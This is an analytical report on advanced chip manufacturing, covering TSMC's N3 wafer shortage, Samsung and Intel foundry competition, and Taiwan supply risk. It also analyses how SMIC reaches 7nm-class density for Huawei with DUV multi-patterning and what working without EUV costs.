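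Until recently, buyers of phones and laptops paid for most of that early period. When N3 went on sale in 2023, the demand came from Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel. Their dies are much smaller than Nvidia's, so fewer of them contain a defect, and a factory can sell a reasonable share even while defects are common. Most AI chips moved to N3 only in 2026, when TSMC had already had about three years of practice. Huawei had earlier filled the same role as the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process. A rival foundry without a large phone business has to start with fewer orders, or with big AI dies that are more likely to contain defects.

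TSMC can also afford the cost of starting up a new process. N2 is still expensive to run, and TSMC expected it to lower the company's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. The margin in the third quarter was still 66.4%. TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, 70 to 80% of it in advanced processes.

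A chip designed for TSMC can't be made at another foundry without extensive changes, because every foundry has its own rules about the shapes it can print and its own library of tested circuits from which designers assemble a chip. Foundries make it much easier to move between their own processes. For example, designs made for TSMC's A14 process will also work on its A13, so customers can get a die more than 6% smaller with little extra work.

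Packaging is the last tie between customers and TSMC. TSMC makes the logic dies and can then join them to their memory using CoWoS, so a customer deals with a single company if something goes wrong. Few competitors can match its record on large packages. 周 reports a yield above 98% for packages with 5.5 times the area a lithography machine exposes at once. But this tie is getting weaker. In July Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth, and that he welcomed alternatives. TSMC earns most of its money from wafers, so it benefits when another company packages dies that would otherwise wait. Google and Amazon already use Intel's packaging technology, EMIB, for some of their AI chips, according to Chiam and colleagues.

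### The shortage of N3 wafers

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies in 2025. Memory and packaging were scarcer that year. A year later, N3 wafers were also in short supply because so many companies had moved to that process at once. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and parts of AMD's MI400 all use some version of N3, as do many of the processors and network chips that go with them.

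Chiam and colleagues, writing in March 2026, expected AI to take just under 60% of N3 output that year and 86% in 2027. They expected TSMC to run its N3 lines above nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by moving some steps to other factories, but did not think it could meet demand for another two years. TSMC had been slow to expand. The AI boom began in late 2022, but the company's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, and it can't install new machines until it has a finished cleanroom for them.

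For now, an AI company can get more wafers mainly when another customer gets fewer. Phone chips were due to use about 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a quarter of those wafers would be enough to make about 700,000 more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7, if memory and packaging were available. TSMC decides who gets the wafers, and it has favored AI customers, whose large dies and complex packages bring in more money.

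TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it has reached its target, but has made an exception for N3. It is converting 5 nm equipment to N3 in Taiwan and building new factories. According to 张, one in Tainan should start production in the first half of 2027, followed by one in Arizona in the third quarter. A second in Tainan and one in Japan are due in 2028. N2 will also reduce demand for N3, because phone makers are moving to N2 and TSMC expects to more than double N2 capacity in 2027.

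The shortage has been very profitable. TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, 41% more than a year earlier, and its net profit rose 68.7%, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 68% of revenue. The company forecast $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion for the fourth quarter and growth of about 44% for the year. N3 overtook the 5 nm processes during 2026 to become its largest source of wafer revenue:

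| Share of TSMC's wafer revenue | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | none | 3% | 8% |
| 3 nm | 25% | 30% | 33% |
| 5 nm | 36% | 33% | 28% |
| 7 nm | 13% | 11% | 10% |
| All four | 74% | 77% | 79% |

### Samsung and Intel

A shortage on this scale should help TSMC's competitors, and both Samsung and Intel won business in 2026. Neither has yet replaced TSMC for a leading data center chip.

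Samsung's best-known customer is Tesla, which signed a $16.5 billion supply agreement in 2025. Samsung will make Tesla's chips on its 2 nm process in Taylor, Texas, in a factory that is about two years late. Trial production could start in the second half of December 2026 and mass production in 2027, 世界新聞網 reports, with Tesla's AI6 chip to follow late that year. Samsung and TSMC are both due to make the earlier AI5, a chip for self-driving systems. Tesla can use both foundries because it was willing to have the chip designed twice. Nam (2026) reported in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* that Samsung had finished designing its version by July.

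Other orders are less certain. Broadcom, which works with Google on its TPUs, might use Samsung's 2 nm process. Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, argues that the yield in Taylor will decide whether Samsung can build a broader recovery on its big orders. Samsung's second factory there has reportedly sold all its planned output, mostly to AMD, though Samsung declined to comment. But according to TradingPedia's *Samsung 2nd Texas Fab Tapped for AMD, Nvidia HBM Supply* (2026), the factory will make base dies, the bottom layer of an HBM stack, for AMD and Nvidia, and will not start production until 2030.

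Intel announced its first outside customer for 18A, its 2 nm-class process, on 18 November 2026. Chief executive Lip-Bu Tan did not name the customer or give the size of the order. The customer will use 18A-P, an improved version that entered early, low-volume production in June. It may not be the first, because ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026) notes that reports in October 2025 had already said Intel would make Microsoft's Maia 2 AI chip on 18A or 18A-P. Intel has publicly named Microsoft only as a customer for EMIB packaging.

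Tan also said that the yield on 18A had reached about 70%, up from a level he called "horrible" when he took over in March 2025. That figure is hard to interpret without the die size, because a process that yields 70% on a small laptop processor would have a much lower yield on a die as large as Nvidia's. Intel is also short of capacity for its own products, and Tan acknowledged in October that it could not meet customer demand, according to Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC*. Intel's next process, 14A, is due to reach volume production in 2028, the same year as TSMC's A14.

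Customers cannot switch foundries quickly even when a rival has room. Wei told investors in July that a company needs about five years to learn the new process, make test chips, prepare capacity and raise output. He has an interest in making this sound difficult, and Tesla's plans suggest that part of it can go faster, since AI6 production is planned to start only about two years after Tesla's agreement with Samsung. However, Samsung had started building the Taylor factory in 2022, five years before AI6 is due. Wei's estimate therefore seems about right when the foundry still has to build the factory, but too long when the building is already there.

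### Arizona and the risk to Taiwan

TSMC's American factories address a different weakness, the concentration of production in Taiwan, which China claims. The company has raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion, which will pay for packaging and several factories for 2 nm and newer processes. It has given no firm schedule for the latest $100 billion. The second Arizona factory is finished, and TSMC is installing equipment for N3. 周 expects a third to contribute from 2028 at the earliest.

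Taiwan will remain the center of production for years. TSMC is building 13 factories there for advanced chips and packaging, compared with five or six abroad. It is increasing N2 production in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, and its N3 wafers also come from Taiwan until the Arizona factory starts up in 2027. N2 and N3 together brought in 41% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

TSMC is also looking at sites in Texas and talking to Terafab, a chip factory project backed by Elon Musk's companies, about using its capacity. Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any shared factory. More plants in America would protect customers against a blockade or an earthquake in Taiwan, but the industry would depend just as much on TSMC.

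Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much computing power AI would lose if Taiwan's output stopped. Nvidia's expected production in 2026 is 23 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.9 million a month, and nearly all of it depends on Taiwan. A logic die is finished about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packaged about 8 weeks before, so Nvidia could keep shipping for roughly two months if Taiwan's packaging plants stopped along with its chip fabs. Over the first year, it would lose about ten months of production, or 19 million H100-equivalents, which is more than 20 times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

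The true figure could be lower, because Nvidia may have dies in stock and can get some from plants outside Taiwan. It could also be much higher, because the estimate leaves out Google, Amazon and AMD, as well as the growth Nvidia expects. Lost production of phones, cars and other products that use TSMC's chips would add to the economic damage. Samsung and Intel could not fill the gap, because together they have only about a tenth of advanced production, and few designs are ready for their processes. AI chips already in data centers would keep working, so the United States would not immediately lose its lead in computing power. But its computing power would grow much more slowly than it does now, while SMIC could go on making chips for Huawei.

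### TSMC's dies in Huawei's chips

Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, but the Ascend 910C, the chip it relied on in 2025, still contained TSMC silicon. A teardown showed logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI. Huawei had bought about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company.

Foundries such as TSMC can be deceived in this way because they do not necessarily know who will use the dies they make. The American rule of May 2020 covered only chips that a foundry knew were going to Huawei, so a buyer could get around it by hiding where the chips were going.

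Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced about 610,000 Ascend 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025. Each contains two logic dies, so Huawei needed at least 1.2 million dies, many of which came from TSMC. Huawei's output in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese factories could make by themselves.

TSMC gave Huawei a supply of large 7 nm dies from a factory with years of experience making them. The process had little or no advantage in density, because SMIC was already making 7 nm-class chips. Huawei switched to smaller dies in the Ascend 950, when it had to rely much more on SMIC. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its stockpile in 2026.

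## How far older lithography can shrink a chip's circuits

With its stock of TSMC dies running out, Huawei depends on what SMIC can make with immersion DUV machines. A single exposure on one of these machines prints lines at a pitch of about 80 nm, yet the finest wires in N+3, SMIC's densest process, have a pitch of 32.5 nm. SMIC reached that pitch by multi-patterning, and gained further density by rearranging the parts of each circuit to take up less room.

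### Splitting a pattern between exposures

The simplest kind of multi-patterning, called litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE), splits one dense pattern between two reticles, also called masks. The factory exposes and etches every other line at a pitch of 80 nm, coats the wafer with fresh resist, then exposes and etches the remaining lines in the gaps. The finished pattern has a pitch of 40 nm.

The spacing then depends on how accurately the second exposure lines up with the first. Heise online gives an alignment error of 1.6 nm for a machine that ASML may still sell to China. If lines and gaps are each 20 nm wide, an error of that size narrows the gap on one side of a line to 18.4 nm and widens the gap on the other side to 21.6 nm. Wires that are closer together slow each other's signals, and a large enough error makes them touch. Three or four exposures allow finer pitches, but more patterns can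 then be misaligned.

### One line becomes two, then four

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) makes all the lines from one exposure:

1. The factory prints and etches a row of temporary lines, called mandrels.
2. It coats them with a thin, even film that covers their tops, their sides and the floor between them.
3. It etches straight down until only the film on the sides remains. Each mandrel now has a thin wall, called a spacer, on either side.
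4. It removes the mandrels, which leaves two spacers for every printed line, at half the printed pitch.
5. It etches the pattern of the spacers into the material below.

The width of the mandrel and the thickness of the film determine where the lines go, so no second exposure has to line up with the first. The method depends on very even films, and Bits&Chips' *China lines up multi-patterning to bypass EUV* says the key to the method is advanced atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film in extremely thin layers.

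Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the cycle, using the first spacers as the mandrels for a second set. SMIC makes N+3's fins this way. Ahmad and Wagner, who reconstructed the steps from a finished chip, conclude that the factory prints lines at a pitch of 128 nm. The first spacers halve the pitch to 64 nm, and the second halve it again to 32 nm. Each second spacer protects a strip of silicon that becomes a fin. The fins in the processor cores also fit a more unusual scheme with two printed pitches, 120 and 110 nm, but the fins in the memory cells made a single 128 nm grid the better explanation.

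The fins come out evenly spaced only if two sums are right:

printed line width + first film thickness = 64 nm

first film thickness + second film thickness = 32 nm

For example, a printed line 40 nm wide would need films 24 nm and 8 nm thick. If the line came out 2 nm too wide, the fins would be 32, 34, 32 and 30 nm apart. SAQP avoids the alignment error of LELE, but small errors in line width or film thickness still make the spacing uneven.

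An immersion machine can easily print lines at a pitch of 128 nm. Starting from 80 nm, self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) gives a pitch of 20 nm. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, considered this small enough for any 3 nm process. The finest wires in TSMC's 5 nm process, N5, need a pitch of only 28 nm, according to Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*. SMIC can therefore draw lines as fine as those in N5, so something other than line pitch must explain why it has not matched N5.

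### Cuts and connecting holes

Spacers produce long, parallel lines, but a circuit needs wires that stop in particular places, so the factory has to cut the lines. It also has to make holes, called vias, to connect each wire to the layers above and below. The positions of cuts and vias depend on the circuit's design and rarely form a regular pattern that spacers could multiply. When two cuts or two vias are too close together for a single exposure, they have to go on separate masks.

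In *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, Fred Chen, who writes a newsletter on lithography, counts one mask for all the lines in an SAQP layer and up to four more to cut and block them. TSMC's comparison for N5 gives a similar total, with one EUV mask replacing five immersion masks in what Dick James took to be a wiring layer.

Each of those masks has to align with the lines already on the wafer. The wires in N+3's finest layer are about 22 nm wide, with gaps of about 10 nm between them. A cut has to sever one wire completely without touching the next, so it can be off by about 5 nm at most, counting errors in both its size and its position. The cut would also have to be about 32 nm wide, which is narrower than the machine can print directly.

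Factories can get around this by using the spacer method to leave alternate lines in different materials. As Chen explains in *Exploring Grid-Assisted Multipatterning Scenarios for 10A-14A Nodes*, an etch that attacks only one material spares the lines on either side even if the cut overlaps them. The nearest line at risk is then two pitches away. At N+3's dimensions, the allowance grows to about 21 nm and the cut can be about 65 nm wide, which an immersion machine can print. But the two sets of lines now need separate cut masks.

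Designers can also reduce the number of masks by spacing out the cuts that break up a layer's lines. According to Chen's *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique*, the Chinese equipment maker SiCarrier has patented a method that could make a layer with three DUV masks if the cuts are not too close together. Chen adds that EUV has difficulty printing a 28 nm pitch in one exposure, so a factory with EUV machines may also need several masks at that pitch.

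### What happened at TSMC and Intel

TSMC had already shown that a 7 nm process could work without EUV. It began volume production of N7 in April 2018, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm*, and Jones confirms that N7 had no EUV layers. Its finest wires had a pitch of 40 nm, which double patterning can reach. The fins, at about 33 nm, were too fine for SADP, but fins form much more regular rows than wires do. TSMC therefore reached about 91 MTr/mm² without the most difficult kind of wiring. It moved to EUV soon afterwards, and N5 has more than ten EUV layers.

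Despite its name, Intel's 10 nm process was about 11% denser than N7, at 100.8 MTr/mm². Intel had trouble using SAQP in volume production, according to Bits&Chips, and the process ran years late. Intel had introduced several other difficult changes at the same time, so SAQP was probably not the only cause. The company eventually made these chips in large numbers and renamed the process Intel 7.

TSMC's experience shows that DUV is good enough for mass production in the 7 nm class. Intel's experience is closer to what SMIC is attempting now, since N+3 also uses SAQP for its finest wires and shares some of Intel's layout choices. Intel got that combination to work, but it took years, even with decades of experience and free access to Western equipment.

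### SMIC's three 7 nm-class processes

Most evidence of what SMIC can make comes from companies that buy finished products and take the chips apart. In 2022, TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* reported the first such finding, a SMIC chip in a cryptocurrency-mining machine. Clarke's *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights* identifies the process used to make the chip as N+1.

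Jones estimated that SMIC's N+1 process fit 89 million transistors into each square millimeter, close to the density of TSMC's N7. Some observers doubted that N+1 should be called 7 nm, because its transistor gates and second wiring layer had the same pitches as TSMC's 10 nm process, and its fins were even further apart. SMIC reached the higher density by packing the parts of each circuit more tightly. Jones suggested that it had kept the gates far apart to get acceptable performance.

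Jones also expected SMIC to shrink its pitches to match N7's as its next step, while keeping its compact layout, and he thought 2023 was a reasonable goal.

Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro in 2023, and TechInsights found that SMIC had made its Kirin 9000s processor on N+2. The die measured 107 mm², 2% larger than the Kirin 9000 that TSMC had made for Huawei on N5. N+2 was only slightly denser than N+1. Its main advance, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis*, was that it could make a complete phone processor, including the built-in memory. Such a processor is much more demanding to make than a mining chip.

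SMIC used its N+3 process to make the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that N+3 is meaningfully denser than N+2 but "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

In June 2026, Ahmad and Wagner published a more detailed comparison. Their team at SemiAnalysis cut thin slices in two perpendicular directions through the logic and memory of the Kirin 9030 and of MediaTek's Helio G99, a cheap phone processor made on TSMC's N6, and photographed them with an electron microscope. The comparison is useful because both foundries developed these processes from earlier 7 nm ones, but only TSMC could use EUV. In the table, M0 is the wiring layer closest to the transistors, and M1 to M3 lie above it. The N+2 dimensions follow from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner give.

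| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| M0 pitch | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| M1 pitch | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| M2 pitch | 42 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| M3 pitch | 44 nm | 44 nm | 40 nm |
| Logic density (MTr/mm²) | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

N+3 is about 5% denser than N6, but it is harder for SMIC to make. Its M0 wires are too fine for double patterning and show the alternating widths that SAQP tends to leave. Its M1 pitch of 38 nm is the finest that SADP can reach with an immersion machine. N6 needs at most double patterning in these layers. SMIC met Jones's target with N+3, about two years later than he had hoped.

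The findings of the two teardowns are consistent about 5 nm. By the same measure, N5 has 137.6 million transistors per mm², so N+3 is about 18% less dense.

N+3's M0 pitch is also smaller than the 36 nm in Intel's newest laptop processors, made on 18A, but Intel's densest 18A circuits still have about 1.6 times the density of N+3. M0 carries only short connections inside a circuit, and Intel moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer, so the wires on the front don't need to be so close together. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* also concludes that the tighter pitch does not make N+3 a rival to 18A.

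Ahmad and Wagner measured only a small number of slices, so their figures for the smallest features are approximate. Huawei's figure for the Kirin 9030 Pro is much higher, about 155 MTr/mm², according to ITHome's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝*. That figure is based on a different count, so it can't be used to judge whether N+3 has caught up with N5.

### Density from layout

Designers assemble logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that all have the same height and fit together in rows. The usual density measure, which Intel's Mark Bohr promoted, combines two of them. A NAND gate, one of the simplest logic circuits, has 4 transistors and counts for 60%. A scan flip-flop, which stores one bit, has 32 transistors and counts for 40%. In a process like N+3, they are 3 and 19 gate pitches wide, so

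density = (0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 32/19) / (gate pitch × cell height)

The numerator is 1.474. Dividing it by 57 nm × 228 nm gives 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, the figure for N+3. A foundry can therefore raise its density by placing the gates closer together or by making the cells shorter or narrower. Finer printing helps with all of these, but SMIC also used three layout methods.

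One way to make cells shorter is to use fewer fins. Each cell holds two kinds of transistor, one above the other, and each transistor has several fins side by side. Early fin processes used three or four per transistor, while N+3 uses two. On TSMC's N7, cells with three fins per transistor were 300 nm tall and cells with two were 240 nm. But a transistor with fewer fins carries less current, so it switches more slowly.

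SMIC's N+3 process also puts the gate contact directly over the active part of the transistor. Chipmakers used to place this contact off to one side, where it was less likely to cause a short circuit, but the gate had to extend sideways to reach it. Removing that extension makes the cell shorter. N6 still has the extension, which may help explain why SMIC's cells are 12 nm shorter.

The last method is the single diffusion break. Neighboring cells need a barrier to stop current leaking between them. In older processes this barrier was two gates wide, but a single break is only one. TSMC made this change between N7 and N6. Both have a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 240 nm, but N7 uses double breaks, which make the NAND gate 4 pitches wide and the flip-flop 20. The formula gives 90.6 MTr/mm² for N7 and 107.7 for N6, a gain of 19% without finer lines, but single breaks also make each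 transistor's behavior depend more on what is next to it, so the foundry needs tighter control and the design software needs more accurate models.

SMIC can't get the same gain from these methods again. N+3 already uses all three, and a transistor with a single fin would be too weak for many circuits.

### Density and performance

The Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as Android flagships from three years earlier and uses far more energy than current ones. Ahmad and Wagner found that the Kirin's fastest processor core draws 4.5 W. Apple's low-power core is 20% faster at whole-number calculations and draws 1 W, so it does about 5.4 times as much of this work for the same energy.

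Apple has both a better process and a better core design, and this comparison reflects both. It also compares a Huawei core built for speed with an Apple core built for efficiency. Comparing only the fast cores is fairer, and separating work per clock cycle from clock speed gives a rough idea of where the difference comes from. The clock-speed figures below are the overall lead divided by the lead per cycle.

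| Lead over the Kirin's fastest core (integer work) | Work per cycle | Clock speed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M1 (2020) | 1.35 times | 1.16 times | 1.57 times |
| Arm C1 Ultra | 1.45 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| Apple M5 | 1.6 times | 1.7 times | 2.7 times |

Apple's M1 is the most informative comparison, because it draws about the same power as the Kirin's core and TSMC made it on N5, only one generation ahead of N+3. Most of its lead is in work per cycle, which depends mainly on the design of the core. With Apple's designers, Huawei could probably close much of that gap without a new process. Newer chips also run at much higher clock speeds, which depend more on the process because better transistors can switch faster at the same voltage.

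The two causes overlap, though. A core that does more per cycle usually needs more transistors, and a denser process makes room for them. The choice of cells in SMIC's process may also limit the clock speed. TSMC offers a version of N6 with three fins per transistor for the parts of a chip that have to be fast, but Ahmad and Wagner found only two-fin cells in the Kirin, even in its fastest core.

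Huawei got more from N+3 in the graphics processor. It went from 4 compute units to 6 and raised the clock speed by 11%, which should make the processor about 67% faster. Tests showed gains of 70 to 79%, and the area of the whole graphics section grew by only about 10%. The graphics processor is a better guide to AI chips than the processor cores are, because AI work also divides among many identical units. The best phones of 2026 are still about 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast in the same tests.

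A phone processor is also much smaller than an AI die. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights doubted that N+3 would be viable for AI chips because too few dies would work, though SMIC is now making the Ascend 950 on N+3.

### N+4 and N+5

SMIC has announced no successor to N+3, but Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a theoretical N+4 would have a density of about 138 MTr/mm², the same as TSMC's N5. Their theoretical N+5 would reach about 164 MTr/mm², comparable to the faster, less dense version of Intel's 18A.

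| | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density (MTr/mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+3 | 57 nm | 228 nm | 113.4 |
| SMIC N+4 (projected) | 54 nm | 198 nm | 137.8 |
| SMIC N+5 (projected) | 53 nm | 170 nm | 163.6 |
| TSMC N5 | 51 nm | 210 nm | 137.6 |

Most of N+4's gain would come from shorter cells. SMIC would reduce the number of M0 wires in each cell from five to four, which leaves less room for connections. It would also move the two kinds of transistor closer together, as Intel did on Intel 4 and TSMC did on N3. The M2 wires would have to shrink from 40 nm to about 35 nm, which is too small for SADP, so another layer would need SAQP. M1 would probably need it too, unless SMIC went back to one M1 wire per gate and accepted less flexible wiring.

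The gate spacing would also have to shrink from 57 nm to 54 nm, which Intel achieved on its 10 nm process without EUV. Each of these changes therefore looks possible, but SMIC would have to make them all at once, and Ahmad and Wagner expect N+4 to take longer and leave less room for error than N+3 did.

Epoch AI forecasts that the Ascend 970 will use a process about 20% denser in late 2028, about eight years after TSMC began producing N5. N+4 also fits that forecast.

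For N+5, SMIC would depend less on finer printing and would move the power wiring and some of the transistor contacts to the back of the wafer, which frees space on the front and allows shorter cells. The M0 pitch could even widen slightly, to about 34 nm. But SMIC would have to learn to thin the wafer from behind, expose the contacts without damaging them, and align new wiring with transistors on the other side. Ahmad and Wagner think N+5 would cost far more than a leading process of similar density.

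### Chen's paths to finer patterns

Chen (2025) is more optimistic about how far DUV can go. *Kirin 9030 Hints at SMIC’s Possible Paths Toward >300 MTr/mm2 Without EUV* discusses densities nearly three times that of N+3. Chen has since examined a SMIC patent application, first filed in China in October 2024, with a target metal pitch of 24 nm. With five signal wires and wide power rails, a cell would be 6.5 pitches, or 156 nm, tall. Chen notes that this height is in the range of TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm processes.

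By the same formula, a cell 156 nm tall with N+4's gate pitch would give about 175 MTr/mm². To reach 300 MTr/mm², the product of gate pitch and cell height would have to be about 4,900 nm². Ahmad and Wagner regard 48 nm as the practical limit for gate pitch even with EUV, and at that pitch the cell could be only 102 nm tall. A cell 6.5 wire pitches tall would still measure about 124 nm at a wire pitch of 19 nm, the finest that SAQP allows. SMIC would therefore need fewer wires per cell or a way to stack transistors, in addition to finer wires.

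SMIC may not be aiming for the highest density. Its patent application divides a chip into zones, with SAQP where the wires are finest and LELE at pitches down to 38 nm elsewhere, so that designers can vary the width and spacing of the wires. SMIC uses some masks for both zones, which keeps the total at five, no more than SAQP alone can need. Chen concludes that SMIC is giving up some density for more freedom in design, which would suit Huawei's plan to rely less on shrinking. The application doesn't show that SMIC can make the pattern reliably.

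The number of masks is likely to become a problem before the minimum line width does. At a Shanghai conference in 2023, a local research group presented a model of a 5 nm process without EUV, with a metal pitch of about 30 nm and a gate pitch of about 50 nm. Some layers needed as many as six masks, and Chen, in *CSTIC 2023*, estimated that the chip would need about 80 masks for its multi-patterned layers alone. The group was most concerned about controlling line widths and alignment.

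The Chinese Academy of Sciences has also used DUV to make working nanosheet transistors, the type TSMC introduced with N2, according to Tom's Hardware's *China crafts working 3nm gate-all-around transistors without EUV*. The transistors turn on and off well, but the academy has not disclosed their dimensions, so they could be far less dense than those made with a commercial 3 nm process.

### What the next teardowns could show

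Huawei's next phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro of September 2026, showed no sign of N+4. *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) reports Huawei's claim that it increased density on the same process by stacking two dies. According to an analyst cited by ITHome, the logic die was made on N+3 and the memory die on N+2.

Measurements of a single logic die would test the N+4 projection. A gate pitch near 54 nm, a cell height near 198 nm and M2 wires at about 35 nm would confirm it. If the gate pitch and cell height were still 57 nm and 228 nm, SMIC would not have shrunk its circuits, even if Huawei reported a higher density for the stack. Power wiring on the back of the wafer would be the clearest evidence for N+5.

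The timing of N+4 would also help test Ahmad and Wagner's view of DUV. SMIC took a little over two years to go from N+2 to N+3, and at the same pace N+4 would arrive in early 2028. If it arrived in 2027, they would have overestimated the difficulty. If the Ascend 970 were still on N+3 in late 2028, that would suggest that even they had been too optimistic.

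## What the older method costs in steps, time and faulty chips

SMIC makes N+3 chips in volume, but without EUV each wafer goes through more steps, takes up more time on machines that are hard to replace, and yields fewer working dies. The published figures are fairly good for steps but much weaker for yield, even though yield matters most for AI chips because their dies are so large.

### One fine wiring layer, with and without EUV

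*First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL*, from the Belgian research center imec, compares three ways of making a metal layer with a pitch of 32 nm, almost the same as the 32.5 nm of N+3's finest wires. A factory with only immersion machines makes the lines with one mask and SAQP, then needs three more masks for the cuts, which imec calls "blocks". A factory that also has EUV can print all the blocks in one exposure, or skip SAQP and print the finished wires directly.

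Each mask and each SAQP cycle adds process steps, so the layer needs far fewer steps with EUV. The table uses estimates from imec (2018), with the immersion-only method set to 100.

| 32 nm pitch metal layer | Immersion only | SAQP lines, EUV blocks | Single EUV exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Process steps | 100 | about 40 | about 20 |
| Cost of the whole wafer | 100 | 80 | about 77 |

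Intel reported similar savings when it adopted EUV for its Intel 4 process. The affected part of the process needed only a fifth to a third as many steps as before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Debuts Meteor Lake Die, 'Intel 4' Node*.

The saving in money is much smaller. By imec's estimate, a wafer made entirely with immersion costs about 30% more than one that uses EUV for the critical lines, blocks and vias. Most of the wafer's other layers cost the same either way, and EUV machines are more expensive to buy and run. One EUV layer on Intel 4 costs more than one immersion layer but less than the five immersion exposures it replaces, according to EEJournal's *Moore's Law* (2022).

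EUV causes defects too, because relatively few photons reach each spot on the wafer, and the resulting random variation can leave a hole missing or join two lines. A larger dose of light reduces these failures but slows the machine down. Suppliers had been aiming for about 20 millijoules per square centimeter to keep EUV affordable, but the resist imec selected for 32 nm lines needed 45. Imec's cost estimates date from before factories used EUV in high volume.

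Whether EUV saves money depends on how many immersion exposures it replaces. SemiWiki's *BEOL mask reduction using spacer defined vias and cuts* concludes that DUV is still cheaper for a metal layer and a via layer that together need 10 masks with DUV and 6 with EUV. It also estimates that DUV double patterning uses about 30% less energy than one EUV exposure. Chen likewise prefers two extra DUV masks to one EUV mask because of cost, throughput and availability.

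These estimates are consistent with Intel's and imec's if the break-even point lies between two and five DUV masks per EUV mask. In that case, SMIC's double-patterned layers may cost no more than they would with EUV. The expensive layers are those that need SAQP and several cut masks, and N+4 would have more of them.

### Masks for the whole chip

Most layers don't need EUV, so the total mask count rises more slowly than the count for the finest layers. WikiChip Fuse estimated the totals for several TSMC processes from a graph the company showed at a conference.

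| TSMC process | Masks |
|---|---|
| 16 nm | about 60 |
| 10 nm | about 78 |
| N7, without EUV | about 87 |
| N5, with EUV | about 81 |
| N5, if made without EUV | about 115 |

Without EUV, N5 would have needed 42% more masks than it does. The difference appears larger for Intel 4, which uses 20% fewer masks than Intel's previous process. TechPowerUp (2022) reports that without EUV the number would have risen by 30% instead, which means Intel 4 would have needed about 60% more masks than it does.

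James points out, however, that the total number of process steps on Intel 4 fell by only 5%. Intel still uses SAQP for the finest wires, and many steps don't involve printing. In its teardowns of Intel's earlier processes, TechInsights found four cut masks for the finest metal layer, one more than in imec's plan, and three for the fins.

SMIC has not disclosed how many masks N+3 needs. N+3's density is about halfway between N7's and N5's, so around 100 is a reasonable guess. The number could be lower if SMIC has found ways to share masks between patterns, or higher if its older machines need more masks to keep alignment errors down.

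### Machine time and slower learning

An EUV machine handles fewer wafers an hour than an immersion machine, but it finishes a fine layer sooner because it needs only one pass. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* gives 175 wafers an hour for EUV and 300 for DUV. If the layer needs four masks, an immersion machine completes it on 75 wafers an hour, so matching one EUV machine would take more than two immersion machines. Immersion machines have not become much faster since then, and Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives 295 wafers an hour for a current model.

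The extra passes reduce what SMIC can produce with the machines it has. If lithography limits a factory's output and every mask takes the same time, machines that could finish 1,000 wafers a month on an 87-mask process would finish 870 with 100 masks and about 760 with 115. TSMC could buy more machines to make up the difference, but SMIC can buy the better immersion models only with export licences, which ASML does not expect to get.

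More passes also keep each wafer in the factory longer. The best evidence comes from TSMC, which could compare N6, a process that uses EUV, with the closely related N7, which doesn't. Its 2019 annual report said N6 could make the same products with a shorter production cycle and a better yield because it needed fewer mask layers. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 5-Nanometer Update* reports that one EUV mask replaced two to four immersion masks in some places. SemiWiki also credits EUV with a shorter cycle and better yield in N5. None of these accounts gives the time saved, but imec estimated that simpler patterning could save days or weeks on each lot, the batch of wafers that moves through the factory together.

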